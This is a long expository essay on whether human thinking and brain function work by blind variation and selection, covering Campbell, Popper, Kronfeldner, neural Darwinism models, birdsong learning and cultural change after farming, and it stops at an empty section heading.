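The psychologist Donald Campbell published the best-known version of the idea that human thinking is a kind of evolution in 1960, under the name "blind variation and selective retention". He argued that an idea people already know will work adds nothing to their knowledge, so anything really new must come from trying ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keeping the ones that do.

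Most everyday thinking doesn't feel like blind trial and error. Campbell argued that this is because knowledge from earlier trials can replace a new test. Someone who remembers that thin ice breaks can reject the idea of crossing a thinly frozen pond without stepping onto it. Campbell called such knowledge a "vicarious selector". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes a hierarchy of these selectors, in which higher ones choose among variants of the lower ones.

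Campbell coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" for this approach in 1974 (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he refused to be called its founder because the idea had been around for a century. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, finds a version of it in an 1855 book by Alexander Bain. The book came out four years before *On the Origin of Species*, and Darwin bought a copy but never read it.

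The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view by thinking about science. Any set of observations fits many theories, so observations alone can't produce a theory. Scientists have to guess, which Popper called conjecture, and then look for evidence that the guess is wrong, which he called refutation. Popper thought all living things learn by trial and error, but that Einstein could look for the mistakes in a theory and discard the theory, instead of dying from his mistakes as an amoeba does.

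The psychologist B. F. Skinner applied selection to behaviour. A rat that happens to press a lever and gets food will press it more often, so the consequences select the behaviour. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11* quotes Skinner's view that selection by consequences partly corrects a serious limitation of natural selection, which prepares animals only for a future that resembles the past. Skinner's process is selectionist because it strengthens behaviours without copying them.

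In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged these ideas as a series of creatures:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes the ones that behave badly.
- Skinnerian creatures try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
- Popperian creatures test actions in their heads first, so a bad idea need not hurt them.
- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others made, such as words.

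The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, treats genes and ideas as replicators in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). But he thinks they differ greatly, because people can create explanations, which often apply far beyond the problem that prompted them, while biological adaptations rarely work outside the conditions in which they evolved.

### Is there any other way to create knowledge?

In 2011, a follower of Popper and Deutsch made a stronger claim on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The Popperian argued that evolution is the only known process that creates knowledge, so any AI must use it. The argument started from William Paley's watch. Someone who finds a watch on the ground can tell that chance didn't make it, because its parts suit a purpose. Paley concluded that living things have a designer too, but this leaves the designer's own knowledge unexplained.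 The Popperian thought that explaining knowledge by appeal to intelligence fails for the same reason, and that only variation and selection explain where knowledge comes from. On this view, an AI would need to generate conjectures, criticize them, and judge the criticisms.

The view has some attractions. The Popperian used it to explain why misunderstandings are so common. On this view, listeners guess at a speaker's meaning and correct their guesses, rather than absorbing the meaning directly.

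Another commenter replied that the brain is a second, much faster process that creates knowledge. The Popperian answered that brains evolve ideas internally, which assumed the point in dispute. Others offered computer programs as counterexamples. One program, by the researcher Simon Colton, had produced new concepts and conjectures in number theory, although Colton was not an expert in the field. The Popperian wanted evidence that the code didn't already contain this knowledge, and said that the knowledge in a spam filter comes entirely from its programmer.

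The Popperian also doubted that any existing genetic algorithm had created knowledge. By that standard, variation and selection aren't enough to create it. It is also hard to credit the programmer with a neural network's knowledge, because the programmer supplies the examples and the training procedure but doesn't know what the billions of connection strengths will be. The Popperian blamed AI's lack of progress on the field's neglect of evolution, but neural networks trained by gradient descent have since made enormous progress.

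The claim is also too broad to help a designer much. As a critic in the discussion pointed out, we learn very little about an AI from being told that it will have many ideas and reject most of them.

### What a programmer can do

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky compares natural selection with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Suppose a program saves birthdays to a file, and a programmer wants to change the file's format. The programmer can do several things that natural selection can't:

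- **Plan ahead.** The programmer can write a part that is useless until another part exists.
- **Change several parts at once.** The code that writes the file and the code that reads it have to change together, because changing only one of them breaks the program.
- **Learn from a single case.** If the program crashes on a birthday of 29 February, one crash is enough to suggest a problem with leap years.
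- **Reason about where the fault lies.** The programmer can go straight to the code that checks dates, without trying changes everywhere else.

The change of format would be very hard to make by natural selection. If two mutations are each fatal alone, both have to occur in the same individual. At odds of one in 100 million for each, they occur together once in 10¹⁶ births, or once every 10 billion generations in a species with a million births per generation.

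Yudkowsky admits he does not know how people do all this. A Popperian can answer that programmers also work by trial and error, but in their heads, where a broken design does no harm. This is a good answer for the first two abilities. Someone who imagines changing only half of the code and sees that it would fail can then imagine changing the other half too.

It works less well for the other two. The crash affects which idea the programmer has next. If thinking only compared whole designs and kept the better ones, the crash would just lower the program's score. The programmer's diagnosis about leap years is a guess and may be wrong, but it isn't blind the way a mutation is.

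### What does "blind" mean?

Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings that people often confuse:

| "Blind" means | True of mutations? | True of new ideas? |
|---|---|---|
| Random: all variants are equally likely | No | No |
| Undirected: variants don't arise more often because they would be useful | Yes | No, in most cases |
| Unjustified: nothing guarantees in advance that a variant will work | Yes | Yes |

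When biologists call mutations random, they mean "undirected". Some mutations are more common than others, for example where ultraviolet light damages DNA, but they count as directed only if they are more common because they raise fitness. Hunger doesn't make useful mutations more likely, but it does make people more likely to think of ways to get food.

Kronfeldner's main example is the chemist August Kekulé, who worked out that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both produce the idea and judge it. Kronfeldner calls this coupling, meaning that the factors that make an idea occur overlap with those that make it succeed. Nobody knows exactly what went through Kekulé's mind, but other evidence also supports coupling. Experts solve problems in their field better than novices, and even highly creative people usually study a field for about ten years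 before making an important contribution. Prior knowledge probably matters for lucky finds too, because it helps people recognise them.

Two predictions by the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier show that an idea can be directed, and so not blind in the biologists' sense, but still unjustified until it is tested. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet even closer to the Sun. That planet doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity.

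The claim that all new ideas are blind is false if "blind" means undirected. Campbell later suggested that "unjustified" would be a better word. That makes the claim true but nearly empty, because it then means only that people don't know an idea is right before they have any way of knowing. Kronfeldner calls this change a trivialisation, since the new claim rules out perfect foresight without explaining how anyone comes up with an idea.

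### Did blind variation produce the shortcuts?

Campbell accepted that people use shortcuts, such as rules of thumb, to avoid a blind search, but argued that earlier blind variation and selection had produced those shortcuts. If so, the apparent guidance in thinking comes from many past trials.

The reply explains where a shortcut came from, but not what happens when someone uses it. Mathematicians may have needed a lot of trial and error to find the quadratic formula, but a student who uses it isn't guessing. Kronfeldner likewise objects that a blind process somewhere in a thought's history doesn't make the thought itself blind.

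The reply also covers too much if it counts the trial and error of genetic evolution. In *Where Guesses Come From*, Stein and Lipton (1989) imagine creatures that are born with every belief they will ever have. Natural selection would have produced those beliefs, but the creatures would never guess or learn anything, so it would be odd to call their thinking a kind of evolution. Stein and Lipton therefore leave inborn rules to biology and claim only that the rules people acquire ultimately come from blind guesses.

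Stein and Lipton defend Campbell by comparing rules of thumb to half-formed wings. An early wing couldn't lift an animal off the ground, but it may have helped to trap insects, and it made a real wing possible later. In the same way, a chemist with a puzzling compound starts from explanations that worked for similar compounds. One rule of thumb may come from another, but Stein and Lipton argue that the chain must end in a blind guess. They find such guesses in scientific revolutions, when the old model solutions have failed and scientists must search without them.

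Kronfeldner replies that a half-wing limits which variants can develop, but doesn't make a mutation more likely because it would be useful now. Watson and Szathmáry's work suggests that past selection can make promising variants more common, which would make evolution more like human thinking. But that only helps when new problems resemble old ones. The animal's current problem still has no influence on its mutations, whereas the chemist thinks about this compound because it is the current problem.

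Campbell also claimed that shortcuts themselves use blind variation and selection, which would make thinking itself evolutionary, and not only its origin. Heintz (2018) answers in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* that there is little support for this claim in cognitive psychology. A blind search produces a huge number of useless ideas, which makes it a bad way to think when a predator is approaching. Heintz suspects that Campbell was misled by scientists' stories of sudden insight, which are poor examples of what brains evolved to do.

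Heintz's main criticism extends Kronfeldner's from individual scientists to whole communities. Newton developed calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and it succeeded partly because it was so useful there. Other scientists also shared much of the background knowledge of an idea's inventor, which made the idea easier for them to understand and accept. With genes, by contrast, the chemistry that causes a mutation has nothing to do with whether the animal survives.

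### How much of a discovery is blind?

A weaker version of the thesis can keep the biologists' meaning of "blind" and avoid being either false or trivial. On this version, knowledge narrows the options, and the search among those that remain is undirected. The interesting claim, which may or may not be true, is that thinking relies heavily on this undirected search.

Suppose a problem has 1,024 possible answers, so that finding the right one takes 10 bits of information. If someone's knowledge rules out all but four and gives no hint about which of those is right, knowledge has supplied 8 bits and trial and error must supply the other 2. James Watson was in a similar position when he was fitting models of DNA's four bases together. According to Simonton, Watson knew that one of four combinations had to work, but not which one. Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases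 in DNA, would have narrowed the search further, but Watson didn't use them.

Simonton also treats blindness as a matter of degree. The creativity c of an idea is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the outset, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. All three range from 0 to 1, and an idea's blindness is 1 − v. An unusual idea (p = 0.1) that works well (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41.

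Under this formula, creative ideas are blind by definition, because an idea with v = 1 scores 0. Simonton recognises that this can look like a tautology, but argues that the theory still makes predictions that could fail. An earlier prediction was that people who produce more works have more successes but no higher success rate. Several studies have challenged it, and Simonton now thinks it was misleading to apply a theory about thoughts to finished works.

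Much of the blind search might be hidden. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that the mind combines ideas unconsciously and that only the promising combinations reach awareness. Stein and Lipton add that people may forget their bad guesses, or invent good reasons afterwards for a lucky one. They borrow an illustration from Dennett, in which a trickster tells half of a list of gamblers that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. The trickster then drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. If the list starts with 1,024 names, 32 gamblers will see five correct predictions in a row, although the trickster knows nothing about sport.

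This shows that blind guessing can look like foresight, but not that it happens in the mind. In 1995, Colleen Seifert and colleagues tested what helps people who have put a problem aside. Longer breaks didn't make a sudden insight more likely, but getting stuck and then coming across a chance clue during the break did. Kronfeldner notes that this doesn't disprove hidden guessing, but it fits better with a mind that stays prepared to notice something relevant. The person's knowledge of the problem makes the chance clue useful.

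### Improving one idea or choosing among many

Kronfeldner draws on the work of Margaret Boden, who studies computer models of creativity, to argue that human thinking doesn't seem to work like a genetic algorithm. People usually develop one idea at a time instead of making many copies of the best ones, as a genetic algorithm does. The closest matches are genetic algorithms with a lot of expert knowledge built in. For example, the artist William Latham used one that produced less radical variants but allowed steady development from one picture to the next.

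A commenter in the 2011 LessWrong discussion used this difference to argue against Popper. Natural selection needs competing variants, but Popper describes a single conjecture that improves in response to a problem. That is closer to Lamarck's theory, in which an animal adapts during its life and passes the improvement on. The commenter thought Bayesian updating was more Darwinian because it involves competing hypotheses.

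Whether human thinking is a kind of evolution depends more on how ideas change than on how many are compared. Rechenberg's evolution strategies began with one parent and one altered offspring, so a small number of candidates doesn't rule evolution out. If a scientist altered a refuted theory at random and kept the new version only if it did better, that would be variation and selection, even with just two versions. But if the refutation helps to determine the change, the process is partly Lamarckian.

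Popper used the comparison the other way round, rejecting as Lamarckian the view that observation stamps knowledge directly onto the mind. Le Verrier's work supports both sides to some extent. The errors in Uranus's orbit determined where the new planet had to be, so his search was far more guided than mutation is. But Le Verrier had to guess that a planet was causing the errors, and when he made the same guess about Mercury, he was wrong.

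### Do ideas copy themselves?

The Popperian on LessWrong insisted that evolution applies literally to ideas, because it applies to anything that replicates. Heintz doubts that ideas replicate in the required sense. Scientists rarely try to copy an idea exactly. They change it as they interpret it and apply it to new problems. Ideas may still remain similar across a community because people with similar minds and training reconstruct them in similar ways.

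Dennis Hackethal has proposed that ideas also copy themselves within a single mind. In his "Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind", ideas compete to become common, copying errors produce new ones, and intelligence emerges from the competition. In *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind*, Hoeppner (2021) rejects the theory, although she too accepts Popper's account of knowledge.

Hoeppner's first objection is that copies waste memory. A mind could store each idea once, with a number for its strength, and raise that number whenever the idea would have copied itself. An idea with 500 copies would become one idea with a strength of 500. Hackethal replied that copying may not be strictly necessary but makes many things easier to explain. Hoeppner answered that the two versions behave identically, so copying adds nothing to the explanation. Hoeppner is right as long as identical copies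 have identical effects. If copies in different parts of a mind had different connections, a single number couldn't replace them.

She also doubts that such a mind could have evolved, because the first ideas to replicate would have taken over memory that the animal needed for other things, like a cancer. This objection is weaker if Zheng and Meister are right that people use very little of their brain's storage capacity, since our ancestors' brains may also have had room to spare.

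Her last objection applies whether or not ideas make copies. For Popper, criticism means finding contradictions between ideas and trying to resolve them. But an idea can become common in a mind because it is catchy or comforting, and competition to be common doesn't by itself make a mind look for contradictions. Hackethal's theory therefore explains how new conjectures might arise, but not why a mind would try to refute them.

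## Does the brain run an evolutionary search?

Hoeppner's objection that ideas gain nothing by copying themselves holds only while the copies stay identical. If one copy changes, the mind has both the old idea and the new one. If the new one works better, it can spread and change again. A single idea that only gets stronger or weaker doesn't split into separate versions.

A brain runs an evolutionary search only if it copies something, the copies inherit variations, and selection among them continues over many rounds. The biologist John Maynard Smith used much the same test for anything that evolves. Fire fails this test because it passes nothing on to the fires it lights. A fire started by lightning burns no differently from one started by a match. Ordinary synaptic learning also fails, because strengthening a synapse doesn't copy it.

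### Selection without copies

The best-known evolutionary theory of the brain came from Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies. The immune system makes a vast range of cells, each with its own antibody. When an antibody happens to fit an invader, its cell divides, and the descendants mutate and compete. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Edelman proposed that something similar happens among groups of neurons that mostly fire together. Development produces many different groups, and several may respond to the same sight or sound. The synapses in the groups that respond best become stronger, which makes those groups more likely to respond next time.

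Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues had proposed a related theory in 1973. A growing brain makes more connections than it needs, activity stabilises the useful ones, and the rest disappear. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) notes that experiments have since confirmed that this pruning happens. It adds that the original theory describes only one round of variation and selection, even if that round lasts for years. Changeux later extended the idea to adult thought. In this version, neurons constantly produce short-lived patterns of activity on their own, and the brain stores the few that match sensory input.

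"Neural Edelmanism", Francis Crick's 1989 review of Edelman's book, pointed out that stronger connections took the place of the immune system's dividing cells in the theory. Crick accepted that this could be called selection of synapses, but said the name would then fit almost every theory of neural networks. He was more critical of the claim that selection acts on whole groups. In Edelman's simulation of the part of the cortex that handles touch, a confused mass of connections turned into fairly distinct groups. Crick thought "group formation" was a better name for this, because the groups weren't there at the start to be selected.

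The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod disagreed. A group that responds well becomes more likely to respond again, which he considered closely analogous to a fit organism leaving more offspring.

Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, traced the dispute to two meanings of "selection". In the broad sense of the Price equation, selection happens whenever a trait affects how common something becomes. George Price said the equation applied equally well to choosing a radio station by turning a dial. Edelman's groups fit this broad sense, but they fail Maynard Smith's test because no group of neurons produces another group with the same wiring. Fernando and colleagues concluded that most of the theories they examined, including Edelman's and Changeux's, are selectionist but not Darwinian.

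I think that verdict is right, and so Crick was closer to the truth than Michod. If strengthening counts as reproduction, every brain that learns is Darwinian, and calling a brain Darwinian doesn't explain how it learns.

### What copying adds

The distinction matters in practice only if copying makes a search better. Fernando and colleagues illustrate this with robots looking for the highest peak in a mountain range, each able to measure only its own altitude. If the robots only compete, which corresponds to Edelman's theory, the higher ones get more turns to explore, but a robot stuck on a low hill stays there. If they can also copy, a robot on a high slope can call the others over, and all of them continue from the best place found so far.

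They then compared the two on a harder problem. A simulated robot with a camera had to drive to a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle, while the lighting changed unpredictably. Each method could test 8 million control networks in total, and all the methods used the same kinds of mutation, without recombination. A perfect score was 1.

| Search method | Average final score |
|---|---|
| One candidate at a time, with many fresh starts | 0.03–0.15 |
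| A population that competes for trials | 0.38 |
| The same population, with copying | 1.00 |

The last two methods differed only in whether copies of better candidates replaced worse ones. All 85 runs with copying found a perfect solution, while no run without it scored above 0.51.

This is strong evidence for copying on that problem, but not on every problem. A simple hill-climber, which changes one candidate and keeps the change if it helps, beat a genetic algorithm in a well-known 1994 comparison. Fernando and colleagues also admit that nobody has fully explained why populations with copying do so well. More importantly for brains, every method in the table received only a score as feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that copying beats a learner with detailed error signals.

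### How could a brain copy a pattern?

Neurons in the adult brain don't copy themselves by dividing, so a theory that involves copying needs something else to copy. William Calvin's *The Cerebral Code* (1996) proposes patterns of activity, which spread across the cortex in a mosaic of hexagons and compete with rival patterns for territory. This would pass the test, but the mechanism needs a ring of excitation around each pyramidal neuron. Fernando and colleagues found no evidence for the ring and no working model of the theory.

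Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and others had already proposed a way the brain could copy its wiring. Many brain areas send signals to other areas through orderly maps, in which neighbouring neurons connect to neighbouring neurons. Suppose that in one area, neuron 1 usually makes neuron 2 fire. The map passes both signals on, so their partners in the second area fire in the same order. This strengthens the synapse between the partners, and the second area develops the same connection as the first.

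In simulations, this method copied networks well enough to evolve circuits of 20 to 30 neurons. Larger circuits are harder to copy because the second area must infer the wiring from the pattern of firing alone, and many different wirings can produce the same pattern. Growing new synapses also takes hours or days, which is too slow to help someone working on a problem for five minutes.

Szathmáry's group has therefore concentrated on copying patterns of activity, under the name "Darwinian neurodynamics". In the model by Szilágyi and colleagues, each network stores patterns as memories and can restore one from a damaged version. All the networks respond to the same cue, the program picks the best response, and some networks learn a slightly altered version of it. Sometimes a network responds with a blend of several memories, which works rather like recombination.

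De Vladar and Szathmáry (2015), in *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, found that Hebbian learning could speed up such a search. In their equations, the connections came to reflect which changes had raised fitness, so new variants tended to change in a useful direction. That would make the variation partly directed, unlike mutation. But they assumed the brain can copy circuits and treated the copying mechanism as a "black box", so the result shows what copying could achieve if it exists.

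### Networks that teach one another

Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, filled in the black box with a mechanism that they could simulate. Their model has a population of networks, usually 100, each with 1,000 artificial neurons. Connections inside a network are random and never change. Only the connections to a single output neuron can learn, and the thing that evolves is the signal from that neuron, a wavy line over time. The model works as follows:

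1. Each network learns to produce a random wave of its own.
2. The program translates each wave into a solution to the problem and scores it.
3. Each network compares its score with those of its immediate neighbours, two in a ring or four in a grid.
4. If a neighbour has the best score, it becomes the teacher. The other network adjusts its output connections until its wave roughly matches the teacher's.
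5. The match is never perfect, and the researchers can add noise to make it worse. These errors are the mutations.
6. The process returns to step 2.

One test was the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. To turn a wave into a route, the program measures the wave's height at one moment per city and visits the cities from lowest to highest. Shorter routes get higher scores. If the heights for A, B, C and D are 0.3, −0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the route is B, D, A, C. If a copying error raises D to 0.4, the route becomes B, A, D, C.

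There are 181,440 possible round trips through ten Hungarian cities. In the run that Czégel and colleagues show, a population of 100 networks found the shortest one after 11 generations. They could have tried at most about 1,200 routes by then, and 1,200 routes picked at random would include the shortest less than 1% of the time. But this was only one run, and an ordinary computer can check every route between ten cities almost instantly.

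The other test used "rugged" landscapes, where improvements easily lead to a dead end. Each solution is a string of 20 bits, and its score is the sum of several parts. Each part depends on five of the bits and has a random value for every combination of them. Flipping one bit therefore tends to change several parts at once, and many strings score higher than all their neighbours without being the best overall.

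Czégel and colleagues measured progress in bits:

I = −log₂ q

where q is the share of all strings that score at least as well. A string in the top half has gained 1 bit and one in the top quarter 2 bits, while the best of the million or so strings has gained 20. In every run they show, the population kept improving. Progress came in jumps, when a rare useful error spread from network to network, and the population didn't lose its best solutions in between. A network that learned badly could block the spread in a ring, but in a grid good signals went round it.

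### Too much noise

Performance fell sharply once copying noise reached a certain level, and the gains disappeared. Weaker selection reduced performance only gradually.

Geneticists call this sharp limit the error threshold. Suppose the best string has 20 bits and leaves two copies for every one a rival leaves. If each bit has a 3% chance of changing, 54% of the copies are perfect. The best string then leaves 2 × 0.54 = 1.08 perfect copies for each copy of a rival, so it can spread. At 4%, only 44% of the copies are perfect, the figure drops to 0.88, and the population loses the string even though it is still the best. The noise in the model affects waves rather than single bits, so these percentages don't apply to it, but the reason for the limit is the same.

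A brain that searched this way would have to copy patterns accurately enough to stay below the threshold. Neurons are noisy, and nobody knows whether they can copy patterns that accurately.

The model shows that networks of simple neurons can support an evolutionary search, but not that brains run one. The program calculates the scores and selects which network teaches. Czégel and colleagues suggest that the brain's reward system might do the scoring, but they don't model it. The training rule also uses a running table of a million numbers describing how the neurons' activities are related, and a real synapse has no obvious access to anything like that.

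This model is also an odd basis for arguing that brains evolve their solutions. The score determines what gets copied, but the copying itself depends on a detailed error signal, the difference between the two waves at every moment. A brain that can copy this way already has a much better learning signal than natural selection does. It would need the evolutionary part only for problems where neither the brain nor anyone else can provide a correct answer to learn from.

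### The four-tree problem

Problems that people solve by sudden insight seem a good place to look for an evolutionary search, because the solution is often unlike anything the person has tried. In one, a gardener has to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. This is impossible on flat ground, so the answer is to plant three in an equilateral triangle and the fourth on a hill in the middle, forming a pyramid with four equal faces.

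Trina Kershaw and colleagues gave people four minutes to solve it. Only 1 of 31 succeeded without help. Among people who had first learned about the geometry, practised on similar problems and seen pictures of trees on mountaintops, 16 of 28 succeeded.

Fedor, Zachar and colleagues (2017) tried to reproduce this difference in *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem*, using 100 memory networks like those Szilágyi and colleagues used. Three trees were already in place, and the model had to find the position of the fourth. It first searched only its stored memories, but could later switch to an evolutionary search, in which networks learned altered copies of the best patterns. The untrained version had memories of flat arrangements only. The trained version also had memories of the pyramid, and started its search from patterns close to the pyramid.

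| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| People, after 4 minutes | 1 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Model, after 33 generations | 1 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Model, after 200 generations | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The match at 33 generations is less impressive than it looks. Fedor and colleagues chose that point because it was when the first untrained model succeeded, so the untrained success rate of 1 in 30 was bound to resemble the human result. The trained models also had a large head start, because their extra memories and starting patterns came from random variation around the coordinates of the answer.

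The model's version of the problem is also easy because the score rises steadily on the way to the solution. The untrained models started near the centre of the triangle, at ground level, and each step upwards from there brings the fourth tree closer to the right distance from the others. A simple hill-climber could therefore reach the right height without making any copies. People find the problem hard because they don't think of placing the fourth tree above the ground.

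In another experiment, Fedor and colleagues varied the models' memories and starting patterns separately, using general three-dimensional patterns instead of the pyramid. After 35 generations, the group with flat memories and a three-dimensional start did best, with 26 of 30 solved. The group with three-dimensional memories and the same start had only 11 solved. These models tended to repeat similar attempts, which made them slower to switch to the evolutionary search. Fedor and colleagues compare this to beginner's luck. It gives a falsifiable prediction about people, which they hadn't yet tested.

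### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

Öllinger, Szathmáry and Fedor (2023), in *Search and insight processes in card sorting games*, collected new data from 546 people online, with 78 in each version of the task. Participants sorted cards onto four target cards and learned after each move only whether it was correct. The cards showed shapes that varied in colour, number and form, but matching cards on any of these features was wrong. In some versions, a card belonged with the one target that shared none of its features. In others, the pictures didn't matter, and the cards went onto the targets in turn from left to right. To succeed, a participant had to sort 18 cards in a row correctly within 15 minutes.

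| Version | Solved | Average time of solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only, no shapes | 100% | 0.9 min |
| Matching letters on the cards | 100% | 1.6 min |
| Matching letters below the cards | 94% | 3.6 min |
| Nothing in common, no letters | 64% | 6.0 min |
| Left to right, all cards the same | 90% | 3.5 min |
| Left to right or nothing in common | 88% | 5.6 min |
| Left to right only, shuffled cards | 53% | 5.8 min |

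The shuffled deck was the hardest. A card that belonged on the left could match the left target's colour by chance, so a participant sorting by colour would sometimes be told "Correct!" and stick with the wrong rule. Öllinger and colleagues had predicted this from the theory that insight requires people to drop an assumption about the problem.

They also asked about "Aha!" experiences. In the hardest version with the "nothing in common" rule, 98% of solvers reported one, but so did 58% of those who only had to match letters, so a feeling of insight is poor evidence that someone has found a new way to see a problem.

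The study shows that people can go beyond the obvious rules and that misleading rewards make this harder. It doesn't test whether their brains copy anything. Öllinger and colleagues only sketch an evolutionary explanation at the end. A learner that tested one rule at a time could have had the same difficulties.

### How birds learn to sing

Song learning in birds is the clearest known case of a brain producing variation and then keeping what works. A young zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, usually its father, and then practises for weeks until its babbling resembles that song. Much of the variation comes from a brain area called LMAN. In 2005, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues temporarily inactivated this area in young birds, and the birds' songs immediately became much more regular.

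Birds can use such variation to improve. In 2007, Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard played a burst of noise whenever an adult Bengalese finch sang a certain syllable below a chosen pitch. The pitch naturally varies a little between performances, and within hours the birds were singing the syllable higher and avoiding most of the noise.

Dopamine seems to provide the score. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches while a computer distorted some performances of a syllable. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when a syllable that was often distorted came out undistorted, as if the bird had sung better than expected. Skinner would have called this selection by consequences, a process he compared to natural selection. Wasserman (2025) still defends that comparison in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*.

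The process involves variation, selection and a huge number of rounds, but no known copying. The next performance comes from the same circuit with slightly different synapses, so the process is closer to hill climbing than to the evolution of a population.

Unlike genetic mutation, the variation also becomes biased towards changes that have worked. In 2009, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee trained zebra finches with noise in a similar way. When they then silenced LMAN, most of that day's improvement disappeared at once. LMAN had stopped varying the pitch evenly in both directions and was pushing it towards the pitch that avoided the noise. Over the following day, the improvement became part of the main song pathway and no longer depended on LMAN.

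Birds do copy songs from the previous generation, and they can pass their copying mistakes on to the next. Songs may therefore evolve in a population of finches even if nothing evolves inside any one finch's brain.

### Recasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that trains programs through rewards, and neuroscientists use its mathematics to describe dopamine. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), Hamidi and Deacon propose rebuilding reinforcement learning on evolutionary ideas. They acknowledge that few researchers have taken up neural Darwinism, but see Darwinian neurodynamics as a way for evolution to work within one lifetime.

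In the usual theory, a learner searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Hamidi and Deacon object that evolution also produces variety without aiming at a single best result. Grasshoppers didn't replace grass, and it makes no sense to ask which is better. Hamidi and Deacon think brains likewise need to search for novelty as well as reward.

They also doubt that a single reward can represent everything an animal needs. Suppose a day of foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, while staying at home brings neither, and the animal can tolerate an average risk of 1% a day. It should forage every other day. A single score would subtract a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk. With a penalty of 4, foraging scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the animal should go out every day, while with a penalty of 6, foraging scores −2 and it should never go out. No penalty makes a mixture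 of the two score higher than both foraging every day and never foraging.

The example is a good argument against a single reward, but it would hold just as well in a brain that copied nothing. Hamidi and Deacon rely more on copying when they ask where rewards come from. If patterns in the brain can evolve, some might define what counts as a reward, so an animal could develop new goals during its life. The proposal is conceptual and includes no new evidence from brains.

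Hamidi and Deacon also define evolution broadly, including theories in which the hippocampus selects from ready-made sequences of activity, or in which possible actions compete until one wins. Those theories may be good, but they describe competition between existing patterns, which Edelman and Changeux had already proposed.

### What recording would settle the matter?

Some findings suggest that the brain may copy information. Fernando and colleagues cite evidence that one neuron can take on another's pattern of inputs and so respond to the same things. In 2007, Daoyun Ji and Matthew Wilson found that when rats sleep after running a maze, the hippocampus and the visual cortex replay the experience together. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus trains the cortex through such replay, which would be a kind of copying. But this copying seems to go from one original to one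 recipient, with no sign that altered copies compete and produce copies of their own.

Finding the same pattern in two places isn't enough, because both might be responding to the same sight or sound. A convincing experiment would have to follow a pattern through several generations. Researchers could record many small groups of neurons at once while an animal works on a problem that it can't solve from memory. They would then use light to add an arbitrary change to the pattern in one group, something that no outside signal would produce. If the brain runs an evolutionary search, three things should follow:

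- The change turns up in a second group and stays there after the researchers silence the first.
- The second group passes it on to a third, along with any new errors of its own.
- Changes that bring the animal closer to a solution spread to more groups than changes that don't.

The last step would be to block the copying without disturbing ordinary synaptic learning. If the animal could still learn simple associations but no longer solved new problems, that would suggest it needs the copying to solve them, as Szathmáry's group suspects.

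Fernando and colleagues suggest starting with slices of brain tissue or neurons grown in a dish, to measure how large a circuit neurons can copy and how accurately. If the errors exceeded the threshold, these experiments could rule out a particular mechanism, but not every form of copying, because the theory doesn't yet specify which part of the brain does the copying or whether a generation lasts milliseconds or minutes.

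## Why did human abilities spread so fast after farming began?

People certainly learn skills from one another, though nobody knows whether patterns also copy themselves inside a single brain. The usual evidence for the importance of this learning is how quickly human abilities grew after farming began. In a few hundred generations, people went from villages to cities, writing and engineering, and genetic evolution seems too slow to explain the change.

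### The argument in steps

1. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. At 29 years per generation, that is about 400 generations.
2. Writing, mathematics and engineering all appeared within that time, and often spread through a whole people in a few generations.
3. To reach fixation in 400 generations in a population of a million, a new variant needs an advantage of 2 ln(1,000,000)/400, or about 7%. That is a huge advantage for a single mutation.
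4. So new genes didn't produce these abilities. Learning and culture did.

Mass literacy is an even more extreme case. By common estimates, about 12% of the world's adults could read in 1820 and about 87% can today. If this rise had been genetic, readers would have needed about 75% more surviving children than non-readers in each of the seven generations since 1820. But in many countries, educated people had fewer children than others.

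The third step is too strict, though, because a variant can matter without reaching everyone. A new variant with a 3% advantage would be in half of the population after about 460 generations. The step also leaves out selection on many existing variants, which can be much faster than selection on new mutations. In the earlier breeder's equation example, wolves' legs lengthened by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, which would come to 12 standard deviations in 400 generations. Nobody thinks human minds changed that much, but the short time alone doesn't rule out a large genetic change.

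### What ancient DNA shows

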